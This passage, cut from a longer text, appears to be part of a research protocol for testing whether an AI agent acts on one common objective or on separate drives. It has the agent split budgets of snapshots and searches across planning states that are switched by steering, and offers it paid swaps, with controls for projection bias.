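3. Have it divide one budget among snapshots and searches for each session, which makes four goods. Repeat this on many budgets and from both planning states, starting from the same copy of the notes file each time.
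4. Run half of the planning sessions with a record of the agent's earlier purchases in both states, and half without it.
5. Before delivery, switch the state back and forth and offer swaps for a fee, payable in searches or snapshots that the agent would otherwise receive. Keep the delivery session fixed and state it in every offer.
6. Repeat the planning sessions for another agent with the same record of purchases.

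Each comparison again needs a same-state baseline and a random vector as a control. The experimenter should also check that the agent understands the delivery rule, such as by asking which session will receive the goods. An agent that loses track of the rule under steering will pay for pointless swaps even if it has one utility function.

The strongest evidence for a common objective would be plans that match what the agent buys in each session, stay the same in both planning states, and adjust sensibly when prices change between sessions. The case for separate drives would be stronger if the agent kept planning by its current ranking after reading the record, paid to restrict its later choices, and paid again to undo those restrictions once its state changed. If reading the record removed the conflict, projection bias would be the better explanation. If the agent made the same plans for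 another agent, even a perfect score would not show whether it had any stake of its own in the later sessions.
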